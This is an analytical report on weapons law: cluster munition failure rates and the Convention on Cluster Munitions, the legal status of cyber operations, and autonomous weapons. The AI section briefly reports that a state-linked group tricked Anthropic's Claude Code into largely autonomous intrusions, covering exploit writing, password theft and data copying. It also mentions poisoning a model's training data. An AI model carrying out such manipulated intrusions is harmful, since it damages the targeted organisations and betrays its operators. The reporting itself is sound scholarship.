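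The design of the fuze explains much of the gap. The backup fuze works only if the bomblet has armed, and arming takes several steps that can go wrong in at least twenty ways. For example, a ribbon has to unfurl and unscrew the striker, and a small slide has to move across. As the bomblets leave the shell, one can knock against the next and jam its slide, which disables both fuzes. About half the duds in Lebanon had never fully armed, and in the other half both fuzes had failed.

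The Norwegian tests could hardly have revealed this, because the army fired the shells at flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always works. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets tested the backup fuze, and it failed in nine of them. Without any backup fuzes, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11.

The study has weaknesses. Clearance teams had recorded only sites where duds were found, so the sample leaves out any strike in which every bomblet exploded. Three sites are also too few for a national average, and another clearance group's preliminary estimate for a fourth was only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the campaign for a treaty, paid for the research. But even the lowest estimate is above 1 per cent, and conditions in Lebanon were favourable, with mostly hard ground, well-kept ammunition and professional crews. The M85 left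 fewer duds than the American types, though the researchers could not tell how much of the difference the backup fuze caused.

### From Geneva to Dublin

In November 2006 the parties to the CCW could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where in February 2007 forty-six states committed to concluding one by the end of 2008. This began the Oslo process, which continued with conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. According to the *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2008), the aim was to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

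That phrase could cover every cluster munition or only the worst ones, so delegates spent much of their time on the definition. No internationally accepted definition existed, and most proposals assumed particular technologies, according to a CCW paper issued by the United Nations (2007). Almost every government in the Oslo process was willing to ban old bomblets with no backup fuze. Britain and some others wanted to exempt bomblets that could self-destruct, including their own M85s. Norway and Austria had suspended use of theirs and opposed the exemption.

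The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government could block the treaty. On 28 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the M85. Delegates adopted the text two days later. The M85 study probably helped, because it had discredited the other side's best example, but its effect is hard to separate from that of press coverage and pressure from allies. The treaty took effect on 1 August 2010.

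### What the definition covers

In the text published by the UK government, Article 1 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. This ban is much broader than the one in the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which covers only use and transfer.

Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce only electrical or electronic effects, and those designed exclusively for air defence. The most disputed exclusion is for munitions designed "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The wording, which the German arms maker Rheinmetall reproduces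 in *Convention on cluster munitions*, sets five conditions, and a munition must meet all of them:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the fuze without power.

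Rheinmetall has good reason to publish the text, because it has helped make both prohibited and permitted shells. Its DM662 is a German counterpart of the M396 and also holds 49 M85s. The SMArt 155, made by a joint venture between Rheinmetall and Diehl, another German company, holds two much larger submunitions. Each descends by parachute while its sensors search the ground for an armoured vehicle. If it finds one, it fires a metal slug through the roof. Otherwise, it should destroy itself.

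The CBU-105, an American bomb, uses a similar idea on a larger scale. It releases ten canisters, each of which ejects four warheads that scan for the heat and shape of a vehicle.

| Condition | M396 shell | SMArt 155 shell | CBU-105 bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten | No (49) | Yes (2) | No (40) |
| More than 4 kg each | No (292 g) | Yes | No (about 3.4 kg) |
| Detects a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
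| Electronic self-destruction | No (burning delay) | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Banned | Outside the definition | Banned |

Counting the CBU-105's canisters instead of its warheads would not exempt it, because it carries ten canisters and the exemption requires fewer than ten submunitions. Nor would it help to argue that the canisters are not submunitions because each weighs more than 20 kilograms. Each canister would then be a munition that releases four warheads, and these are too light to meet the second condition.

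The United States judged the same bomb, the CBU-105, by its failure rate. American law restricted exports of cluster munitions if more than 1 per cent of their submunitions failed, and officials said the CBU-105 met this standard. Saudi Arabia bought the bomb and used it in Yemen in 2015. A Saudi official described it as a weapon against vehicles. Human Rights Watch investigators found canisters on the ground with unfired warheads still attached. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States was a party to the convention.

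The limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms are somewhat arbitrary, like the 400-gram limit of 1868, but they are harder to evade because a munition must meet all five conditions to escape the ban. An engineer who redesigned the M396 to hold nine bomblets would still have to make each one more than thirteen times heavier and add sensors and new electronics, which would produce something much like the SMArt 155. The definition's main gap is that it covers design and not performance, so a munition with all five features stays outside the ban even if those features often fail in combat.

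### A failure rate or a ban on designs?

Supporters of a failure-rate limit argued that the law should limit duds because they were the humanitarian problem. All munitions sometimes fail, and a limit would reward manufacturers for making theirs more reliable. It might also win support from the large military powers, which were not going to scrap their whole stock.

Opponents answered that the number of duds matters more than the rate. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) illustrates this with an American missile that carries either a single warhead or 950 submunitions. If both versions fail 10 per cent of the time, 500 single-warhead missiles leave 50 duds and 500 submunition missiles leave 47,500. The same arithmetic supports the convention's exclusion. A hundred SMArt 155 shells would leave 20 duds even if one submunition in ten failed, while a hundred M396 shells would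 leave 49 if the M85 achieved the promised 1 per cent failure rate.

A limit on failure rates is also hard to enforce. King and colleagues note that the M85's failure rate rose to 1.47 per cent when the Norwegian army used a stronger propellant charge, so a state could pass or fail depending on whether it reported that result or the average. Even 10,000 test firings may be too few to prove a rate below 1 per cent, and most governments keep their data secret. Inspectors can't determine a failure rate by opening a shell, as they can the number of submunitions inside. Technical thresholds for AI raise a similar measurement problem.

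Perfectly reliable bomblets would have prevented only a small share of the cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025. Of the 1,063 people recorded as killed or injured that year, 946 were victims of attacks and 117 of remnants, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The toll from remnants will grow, because they will go on killing people for years. The convention's third condition, that each submunition must seek a single target, also addresses the harm from attacks.

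The large military powers tried to regulate cluster munitions through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) rather than ban them all. Seven weeks of talks in 2008 failed, and in November 2011 a review conference in Geneva considered a draft sixth protocol. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones could stay in service if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device or failed no more than 1 per cent of the time, and states could postpone some of the limits for up to twelve years. The United States said the draft would immediately prohibit more than two million of its cluster munitions. Fifty states, most of them parties to the new Convention on Cluster Munitions, declared they could not accept the draft, and the conference ended without a protocol.

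This reversed the usual roles in the CCW, because governments that wanted a strict rule used consensus to block a weak one. They feared that a second treaty would make the newer weapons acceptable again. As a result, Russia, China and the United States accepted no new limits. It is doubtful that they would have kept to the draft. In 2008 the Pentagon had decided to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent after 2018, but in 2017 it dropped the deadline.

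### Use and transfers since 2008

The convention has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Nobody has confirmed use of cluster munitions by a party since 2008. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks. Those stocks had contained 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions.

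States outside the treaty still use cluster munitions regularly. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and Thailand used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026. The Monitor could not establish who used them in Mali, which is a party to the treaty. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations against Israel in Lebanon and against Israel or the United States in Iran, which the Monitor could not verify. In 2025, cluster munitions caused at least 927 casualties in Ukraine. Worldwide, 87 per cent of the casualties whose status was known were civilians.

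The United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, when the country was short of ordinary ammunition. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the government had put off the decision as long as it could. He argued that a continued Russian offensive would do more harm than the weapons would, according to JURIST's *US to provide Ukraine with cluster munitions, despite HRW urging otherwise* (2023). The Pentagon put the failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent. Deminers who had cleared the same bomblets elsewhere thought a rate of at least 20 per cent was more realistic, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counted at least seven transfers by October 2024.

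Some of those shells came from American depots in Germany, which is a party to the convention. The convention does not mention transit, but at least 35 parties interpret the ban as covering transit and foreign stockpiles on their territory, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Germany did not stop the shipments, although its foreign minister said it opposed sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

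In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress it was prepared to let Türkiye send its American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. bne IntelliNews' *Russia demands answers from US, Turkey over cluster bombs for Ukraine* lists 70 missiles, 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, which together contain more than ten million submunitions. In tests, 5 to 23 per cent of the M26's bomblets have failed. At those rates the rockets alone would leave about 81,000 to 374,000 duds. One company due to handle the transfer is from Bulgaria, a party to the convention. Talks on the sale were still under way around the start of September.

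American policy has also become more openly favourable to cluster munitions. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract to buy them from Israel, worth at least $210 million according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command contradicts cluster munition policy* (2026). That December the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention, joined only by Russia.

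### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The convention requires only six months' notice, but a party at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. Lithuania borders both Russia's Kaliningrad region and Belarus, and its government argued that it needed every available means of defence. It also revived the argument that Britain had abandoned in Dublin, claiming "significant advancements" in the technology and better self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the conclusions of the M85 study.

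The ICRC called the withdrawal unprecedented because no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty. Forty-seven countries condemned it. By September 2026 no other state had left the convention, and Vanuatu had joined.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lost many more members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and left between December 2025 and February 2026. The war in Ukraine is a likelier common cause than Lithuania's earlier withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty, which the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), a campaigner for the ban and publisher of the Monitor, blamed for setting an example. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) takes the mine withdrawals as evidence that a ban is fragile when armies still consider the weapon useful and have built it into their defence plans.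 The cluster munitions treaty may have lost fewer members partly because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it.

Sceptics can fairly say that the convention binds mainly governments that do not expect to need the weapon. Lithuania left when its government began to think it might need cluster munitions. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, and Britain and Germany destroyed stocks their armies had wanted to keep. A government that leaves the treaty regains the right to own cluster munitions, but if it has destroyed its own, it must find a supplier, pay for new ones and train its troops to use them. Destroying stockpiles has therefore made the ban harder to reverse than a promise not to use the weapon would have been on its own.

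The convention has had less effect on the states that stayed out. Some of them object when an enemy uses cluster munitions against them, as Israel did after an Iranian missile attack in June 2025, but they have not accepted that the weapon is illegal. Without that acceptance, the ban is hard to defend as customary law, so the older rules still apply to these states. On 5 August 2026 a Russian missile apparently scattered submunitions over a mail-sorting centre in Kyiv, reportedly killing three people. Human Rights Watch's *Russia cluster munition attack on Kyiv a potential war crime* (2026) calls the weapon inherently indiscriminate. Since neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention, a prosecutor would have to prove that this particular attack was unlawful, as the tribunal found the 1995 rocket attack on Zagreb to be.

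## When does a cyber operation count as an attack or a weapon?

A cyber operation is the use of code to enter, disrupt or damage somebody else's computer systems. States have never created a weapons category for harmful code, and instead apply general rules that mostly depend on the operation's effects. A prosecutor investigating the missile strike on the Kyiv mail-sorting centre would not have to prove that a missile is a weapon or that firing one is an attack, but both points would be open to argument if a computer virus had shut the centre down instead.

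Most governments now agree that existing international law applies to cyber operations, but they disagree about what kind and amount of harm triggers the stricter rules.

### Why there is no category of cyber weapons

NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine across the world on 27 June 2017, shows why a category of cyber weapons would have been hard to define. Its makers built it partly from other people's tools. One was EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and an unknown group had published online ten weeks earlier. Another came from Mimikatz, a program for extracting passwords that a French programmer had released to demonstrate a flaw in Windows. Companies also use both tools to test their clients' security.

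A treaty banning hacking tools would take them away from defenders, while an attacker could keep a copy on a memory stick. Britain and Germany could destroy their cluster munitions, but nobody can show that every copy of a program is gone. A tool's purpose may also depend on a small part of it. A spy who wants to read documents and a saboteur who wants to cut off the electricity can use the same backdoor into a power company's network. Governments that use backdoors for spying do not want to give them up.

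In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed something close to a weapons category. Their draft code of conduct would have had states promise not to "proliferate information weapons". Western governments distrusted the draft because it also asked states to curb information that undermined other countries' political stability, an approach that could treat hostile news coverage as just as much of a threat as a computer virus.

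The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines a cyber weapon only by its effects. Lawyers invited by a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn wrote the manual to give their personal opinions, which bind no state. It treats code as a weapon if somebody uses it, designs it or intends it to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. The manual uses the same effects to define an attack, so a government that reads "attack" narrowly will find fewer cyber weapons to put through a legal review.

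### When code amounts to force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". Both articles concern the resort to force, while IHL defines an attack separately.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. The Tallinn Manual borrows the phrase, treating a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Under this test, using code to open a dam's gates and drown a town would be a use of force, just as bombing the dam would be.

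Few real operations resemble a bombing so closely. For harder cases the manual lists eight factors that governments are likely to consider:

- *Severity*: how much harm the operation does to people, property and important national interests.
- *Immediacy*: how soon the harm follows.
- *Directness*: how short the chain is between the operation and the harm.
- *Invasiveness*: how far the operation penetrates systems that the victim meant to protect.
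- *Measurability*: how well the victim can identify and quantify the effects.
- *Military character*: whether the operation is connected with military activity.
- *State involvement*: how closely a government took part.
- *Presumptive legality*: whether the operation resembles conduct that international law does not generally forbid, such as propaganda, spying or economic pressure.

Severity is the most important factor, and an operation that injures people or destroys property will normally qualify for that reason alone. The manual gives the other factors no fixed weights. It offers the list as a prediction of how governments will judge an operation, so two governments could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

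Economic harm is the most likely source of disagreement. The UN Charter's drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to prohibit economic pressure along with force, which is why trade sanctions do not count as force. But in 2019 the Dutch government said it could not rule out that a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects would be a use of force. France said the same year that a cyber operation might be a use of force even if it caused no physical damage.

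Cuba takes nearly the opposite view. In July 2026 its delegate told a UN meeting that cyber actions lack the physical characteristics of an armed attack, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. Cuba fears that a state could claim self-defence over an incident whose origin no impartial body had established. This fear is easier to understand given that the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, while most states require a graver use of force.

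### What counts as an attack in war

An attack under IHL can be much smaller than an armed attack under the UN Charter. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a single rifle shot in an armed conflict is enough.

The definition of an attack matters because the main protections for civilians, including most of the rules on distinction and proportionality, apply to attacks. Most of these rules do not cover an operation that falls short of an attack, such as dropping leaflets. Even in such an operation, an army must take constant care to spare civilians and must respect hospitals.

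The Tallinn experts defined a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. They reasoned that the violence must lie in the consequences, because nobody doubts that releasing nerve gas is an attack, even though the gas, like code, is not violent in the ordinary sense. According to Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, discussions among states increasingly reflect the view that operations expected to cause such harm are attacks.

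A test that requires physical damage comparable to that of missiles or drones leaves out most cyber operations in today's wars. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that operations against energy systems have cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people, and that others have disrupted banking, transport and water supply. Suppose hackers lock the operators of a power grid out of their control computers for two days without damaging any equipment. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether that is an attack. A few required physical damage. The majority also accepted loss of function if the victim had to replace physical parts, and some of that majority would have included cases where the victim only had to reinstall software. Others thought it enough that the system no longer worked.

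Governments have divided along similar lines in their published positions:

- Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that loss of function alone is not enough. The attacker must expect injury or physical damage, though this can be indirect. Cutting the power to a military airfield is an attack if the attacker expects aircraft to crash.
- New Zealand (2020) counts loss of function if it is equivalent to what a conventional attack would cause.
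- France (2019) counts an operation if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily, and the victim has to act to restore it, for example by reinstalling a network.
- Germany (2021) does not require physical damage and includes harmful effects on computer systems and the information in them. It excludes mere intrusion and copying.
- The ICRC (2019) regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the army uses code or explosives.

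The ICRC cites the Protocol's definition of a military objective, which refers to the advantage an army gains from an object's "destruction, capture or neutralization". Including neutralisation would be odd if attacks could only physically damage things. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that shellfire also neutralises a gun by forcing its crew to take cover, so the word is weak evidence about operations that involve no violence.

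The stronger objection to a broad reading is that it may cover too much. Armies have long jammed enemy radio signals without anyone calling it an attack, and war has always inconvenienced civilians in ways that the law tolerates. France's test deals with this objection best, because a radio works again as soon as the jamming stops, whereas a wiped network stays down until somebody rebuilds it. The test also gives commanders a fairly concrete effect to predict. But it still stretches the meaning of "violence", and states that prefer the narrow reading have not accepted it.

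### Is data an object?

Some cyber operations destroy data but leave the computers that store it working. Whether IHL treats such an operation as an attack on a civilian object depends on whether data counts as an object.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data was not an object, at least as the law stood. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which described an object as something visible and tangible. Israel agrees that only tangible things can be objects, and both Denmark's military manual and a 2020 Chilean government statement say that data is generally not an object. United Nations records show that at the July 2026 meeting, Israel gave data as an example of why lawyers should not automatically transfer rules from the physical world, since data has no meaningful physical form and can cross several jurisdictions instantly.

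Norway's military manual generally treats data as an object. France protects "content data", such as bank and medical records, under the principle of distinction, and Finland and Romania have said that IHL protects civilian data. The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce civilians' legal protection. This argument is persuasive given the law's purpose, because it would be strange if an army that may not burn down a civilian archive could lawfully erase the same records from a server. The 1987 commentary is weak evidence for either side, since it was explaining the difference between an object and an aim and was hardly written with computer data in mind.

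There is more agreement about the data of specially protected services. Zhou notes that participants in discussions so far have recognised that rules protecting certain objects and activities also cover the data they rely on. Deleting a hospital's patient records is therefore unlawful even for a government that does not regard data as an object. Tax offices and pension funds have no such special protection.

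### Four operations under both tests

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It varied the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Analysts estimated that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges. Reporters traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

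Stuxnet is the easiest case because it caused physical destruction. The Tallinn experts regarded it as a use of force, and some thought it serious enough to be an armed attack, though Iran did not claim self-defence. It would also be an attack under every reading of IHL, if IHL applied. That is uncertain because no armed conflict was openly under way between Iran and the suspected states, and lawyers disagree about whether a single act of sabotage can start one. Stuxnet is also evidence that code can spread widely and still be selective. It infected roughly 100,000 computers, but its destructive part activated only where it found the equipment used at Natanz.

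According to the British and American governments, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, though Russia denied involvement. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no real way to recover their files. It soon spread to companies far outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the US government put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

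Several of the Tallinn factors suggest that NotPetya was a use of force. The harm was immediate and direct, the hackers had penetrated deep into company networks, and a state's armed forces were apparently responsible. But the harm was overwhelmingly economic, and the governments that blamed Russia condemned the operation without calling it a use of force. IHL could apply because Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014. Under the French test, NotPetya was clearly an attack, and an indiscriminate one, because its makers could not control where it spread. Under Israel's test, it was probably not an attack, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not cover it. This is the least attractive result of the narrow reading, since uncontrolled spread is the usual reason for calling biological agents indiscriminate weapons.

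About an hour before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers sent a data-wiping program to modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working. Both Ukraine's armed forces and civilians across Europe used the network, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

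The invasion was an armed attack, so little depended on whether wiping the modems was a separate use of force. It is harder to say whether the operation was an attack under IHL. Viasat found no physical damage to the modems and said a factory reset could restore them, but it shipped almost 30,000 replacements because this was quicker for some customers. If an attack requires the victim to replace physical parts, the classification could depend on whether a customer reset the old modem or waited for a new one. If loss of function is enough, the operation was an attack, and the Russian commander had to weigh the expected harm to civilian users against the advantage of cutting off the Ukrainian army.

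In December 2024, an operation that Ukraine blamed on Russia took government registers of property, births and marriages offline for weeks before officials restored them. Suppose the hackers had deleted a country's land register and every backup but left the computers working. Families could no longer prove that they owned their homes. Yet under the majority view in the Tallinn Manual, data is not an object, so the hackers would not have attacked any object.

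| Operation | Use of force? | Attack if physical damage is necessary? | Attack if loss of function is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes, on the usual view | Yes, if IHL applied | Yes, if IHL applied |
| NotPetya | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
| Viasat | Doubtful taken alone | Probably not | Yes |
| Wiped land register | Depends on the economic harm | No | Depends on whether data is protected |

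### What states have agreed at the United Nations

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, and since 2004 small groups of government experts, whose reports required consensus, have done most of the work. In 2013 a group of 15 agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 a group of 20 added eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. It also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which are the core of IHL, but did not mention IHL by name.

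The next group ended in 2017 without a report, after Cuba and others objected to the text on self-defence and IHL. The 2021 report, by 25 experts, finally named IHL and said that it applies only in armed conflict. To win over sceptics, the experts added that recalling these principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict.

A larger working group, open to all UN members, then met until July 2025. Its final report again confirmed that international law applies, but EU Cyber Direct's *A New Era in Cyber Diplomacy* notes that the report did not explicitly mention IHL or human rights law. This was a step back from the 2021 text. Governments had accepted more in October 2024, when the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution affirming that IHL protects civilians against the risks of cyber activities in armed conflict. *A steppingstone for more?* (Gisel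 and Rodenhäuser, 2025) calls it the first humanitarian resolution on the subject.

The working group's main achievement was to replace these temporary bodies with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It will meet every year and hold a review conference in the fifth. Like the CCW, it works by consensus. Any state could also veto an outside organisation's attendance without giving a reason. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, including legal scholars from the University of Exeter who had helped write a handbook on the law.

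### A treaty, or the law that already exists?

One day of the July session was devoted to international law. Russia argued that the special characteristics of digital technology prevent existing law from applying automatically and in full. It wants to make the voluntary norms binding and has circulated the outline of a Convention on International Information Security. China called the outline a very good basis for discussion, and Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Algeria also supported new binding rules. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, suggests that binding obligations could help prevent the spread of malicious software and hardware, the closest thing to a weapons category in the current debate.

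Russia and Iran cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. Iran argued that states would not have needed to negotiate it if existing law had been enough. But the convention mainly covers criminal law and police cooperation, so while it shows that states can agree on a digital treaty, it is little evidence of whether the Charter or IHL has gaps. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, describes a UN meeting in January 2027 on a possible protocol to the convention as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". Western governments had the same suspicion of the 2011 code.

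The United States said that existing law "remains fit for purpose" and that it would not accept a debate on international law as a "stalking horse for treaty-making", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. South Korea also considered existing law sufficient. Ireland said there were gaps in states' shared understanding of the law, but no clear sign of significant gaps in the law itself. France remarked that the keenest supporters of a new treaty were the ones trampling on existing law. This was fair given Russia's war against Ukraine, but Russia's record does not prove that a new treaty is unnecessary.

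Some states belonged to neither camp. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing law now and adding specific rules later. Algeria accepted that IHL applies in full but still wanted a treaty. Kiribati, with a delegation of three, asked for patience. Its delegate said the country had spent three years negotiating the cybercrime convention, and at the end "our networks at home were not one day better defended". Kiribati wanted help applying existing law before it took a position on new law.

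The Western answer would be more convincing if the states giving it agreed on what existing law requires. France, Germany and Israel all reject a new treaty, but they would disagree about NotPetya. The Russian proposal to make the eleven norms binding would not settle the hardest questions about IHL either, because the norms do not define an attack or mention the status of data.

### What the effects-based approach has achieved

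Because the rules are general, states could apply them to new kinds of code without waiting for a treaty. The Charter and the Protocol did not need amending after Stuxnet, and nobody had to classify it as a worm or a virus. An engineer cannot avoid the rules by rewriting a program, whereas armies once avoided the 1899 gas declaration by changing the container. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which states that anyone can commit a war crime by cyber means, whether or not they act for a party to the conflict.

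The debate has also led more than 100 states to publish positions on how international law applies, about 80 of them through the common positions of the African Union and the European Union. At the July session, 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Norway, called the omission of IHL from the 2025 report regrettable and proposed five legal topics for structured discussion. In a parallel project, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft guide on 1 April 2026 and aimed to finish it by the end of the year.

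But an effects-based rule applies only once somebody uses the code, or at least prepares to. It doesn't limit developing, storing or selling the code, although some governments separately control exports of intrusion software. It also doesn't assign anyone to establish who was responsible. Most hostile operations fall below both thresholds, either because they happen in peacetime and cause no physical harm or because they only steal information. Other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs, may cover some of them. States disagree about those rules too. New Zealand pointed out in July that they have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive enough to count as intervention.

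### AI in military cyber operations

In November 2025 the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy asked a group of scholars whether AI changes this analysis. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (January 2026) summarises their discussion. AI makes cyber operations harder to detect, because malware can rewrite its own code to get past defences. It also increases their scale and success rate, and lets more people carry them out. Some participants called this a difference of degree, since the effects on the victim are the same. Others worried that there might be more operations than states could defend against, and thought lawyers should keep their conclusions under review. The paper supports the view that the difference is one of degree.

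In a case that became public during the workshop, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its Claude Code system into breaking into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. With little human supervision, the system found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and copied data. Under the tests above, this was spying rather than a use of force or an attack, and the classification would be the same if people had done all the work by hand.

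AI makes two older disputes more important, one of which concerns data. Some experts separate "content data", such as the material used to train a model, from "process data", which on their view includes the model itself. Others would protect only essential data. The Lieber Institute summary calls the distinction between essential and non-essential data impractical, because nobody could say when data stopped being essential. The choice matters because an enemy can corrupt a model by adding a small amount of false material to its training data, and the errors can then pass into every system that relies on the model.

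The other dispute is about civilians who build the tools. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. Most participants thought a developer who no longer controls or oversees an AI tool has stopped taking part, like someone who has planted a roadside bomb and gone home, unless they are likely to take part again. Participants disagreed about company engineers who work alongside troops. Some thought the engineers lose protection only while they are changing the system, and others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to update it, which could be the whole length of a contract.

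Foreseeability may be a bigger problem than either. Proportionality and the Tallinn definition of an attack both depend on what a commander expects to happen. If malware rewrites itself after release, its commander may not be able to predict its effects, and the workshop found that current testing methods often cannot provide much more certainty. A commander who cannot predict whether a program will stay inside an enemy headquarters has a good legal reason not to release it, but the rules set no limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable.

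In its statement to the July session, *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), the ICRC went a little further than the workshop by asking states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities "or whether additional limits are needed".

Diplomats are also asking whether the cyber process could serve as a model for military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published in September 2026 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, looks for lessons in areas such as cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Practical arrangements like the UN's directory of national contact points for cyber incidents should be fairly easy to copy. The legal tests would be harder to carry over because they depend on what harm the code did, and software that recommends targets injures nobody directly.

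The Global Mechanism's two working groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. One of them, led by Australia and Egypt, covers emerging threats and new technology, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. This group can discuss the ICRC's question but has no power to settle it. The United States has already said it will not support any text suggesting that new binding obligations are required.

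## Why do autonomous weapons still have no category of their own?

An autonomous weapon system is usually described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons under the CCW, but no treaty names them. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to spend two more years writing "an instrument" on the subject and left open whether it would be legally binding.

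After years of argument, delegates included a definition of autonomous weapons among the points they agreed on in 2026. But Russia and the United States still did not want binding limits on weapons they expect to be useful, and either could block them because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus.

### What makes a weapon autonomous?

Autonomy is harder for an inspector to find than the bomblets in a shell because it is a way of operating that many kinds of weapon can have, and the same weapon may have it at some times and not others. The crew of a ship's air-defence gun, for example, can approve each burst or switch the gun to a mode in which it fires by itself at anything approaching fast enough. A broad definition of autonomous weapons would therefore include defences that navies have used for decades, and perhaps landmines, which also explode without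 anyone deciding to attack at that moment.

A very narrow definition causes the opposite problem. In 2018 China limited the term to weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they started and that could keep learning in ways humans did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would have changed very little.

The word "lethal", which appears in the official name of the talks, caused a separate dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter on the September 2025 session, warned that an instrument might cover only some types of autonomous weapon. Austria said that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The United States was confident that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

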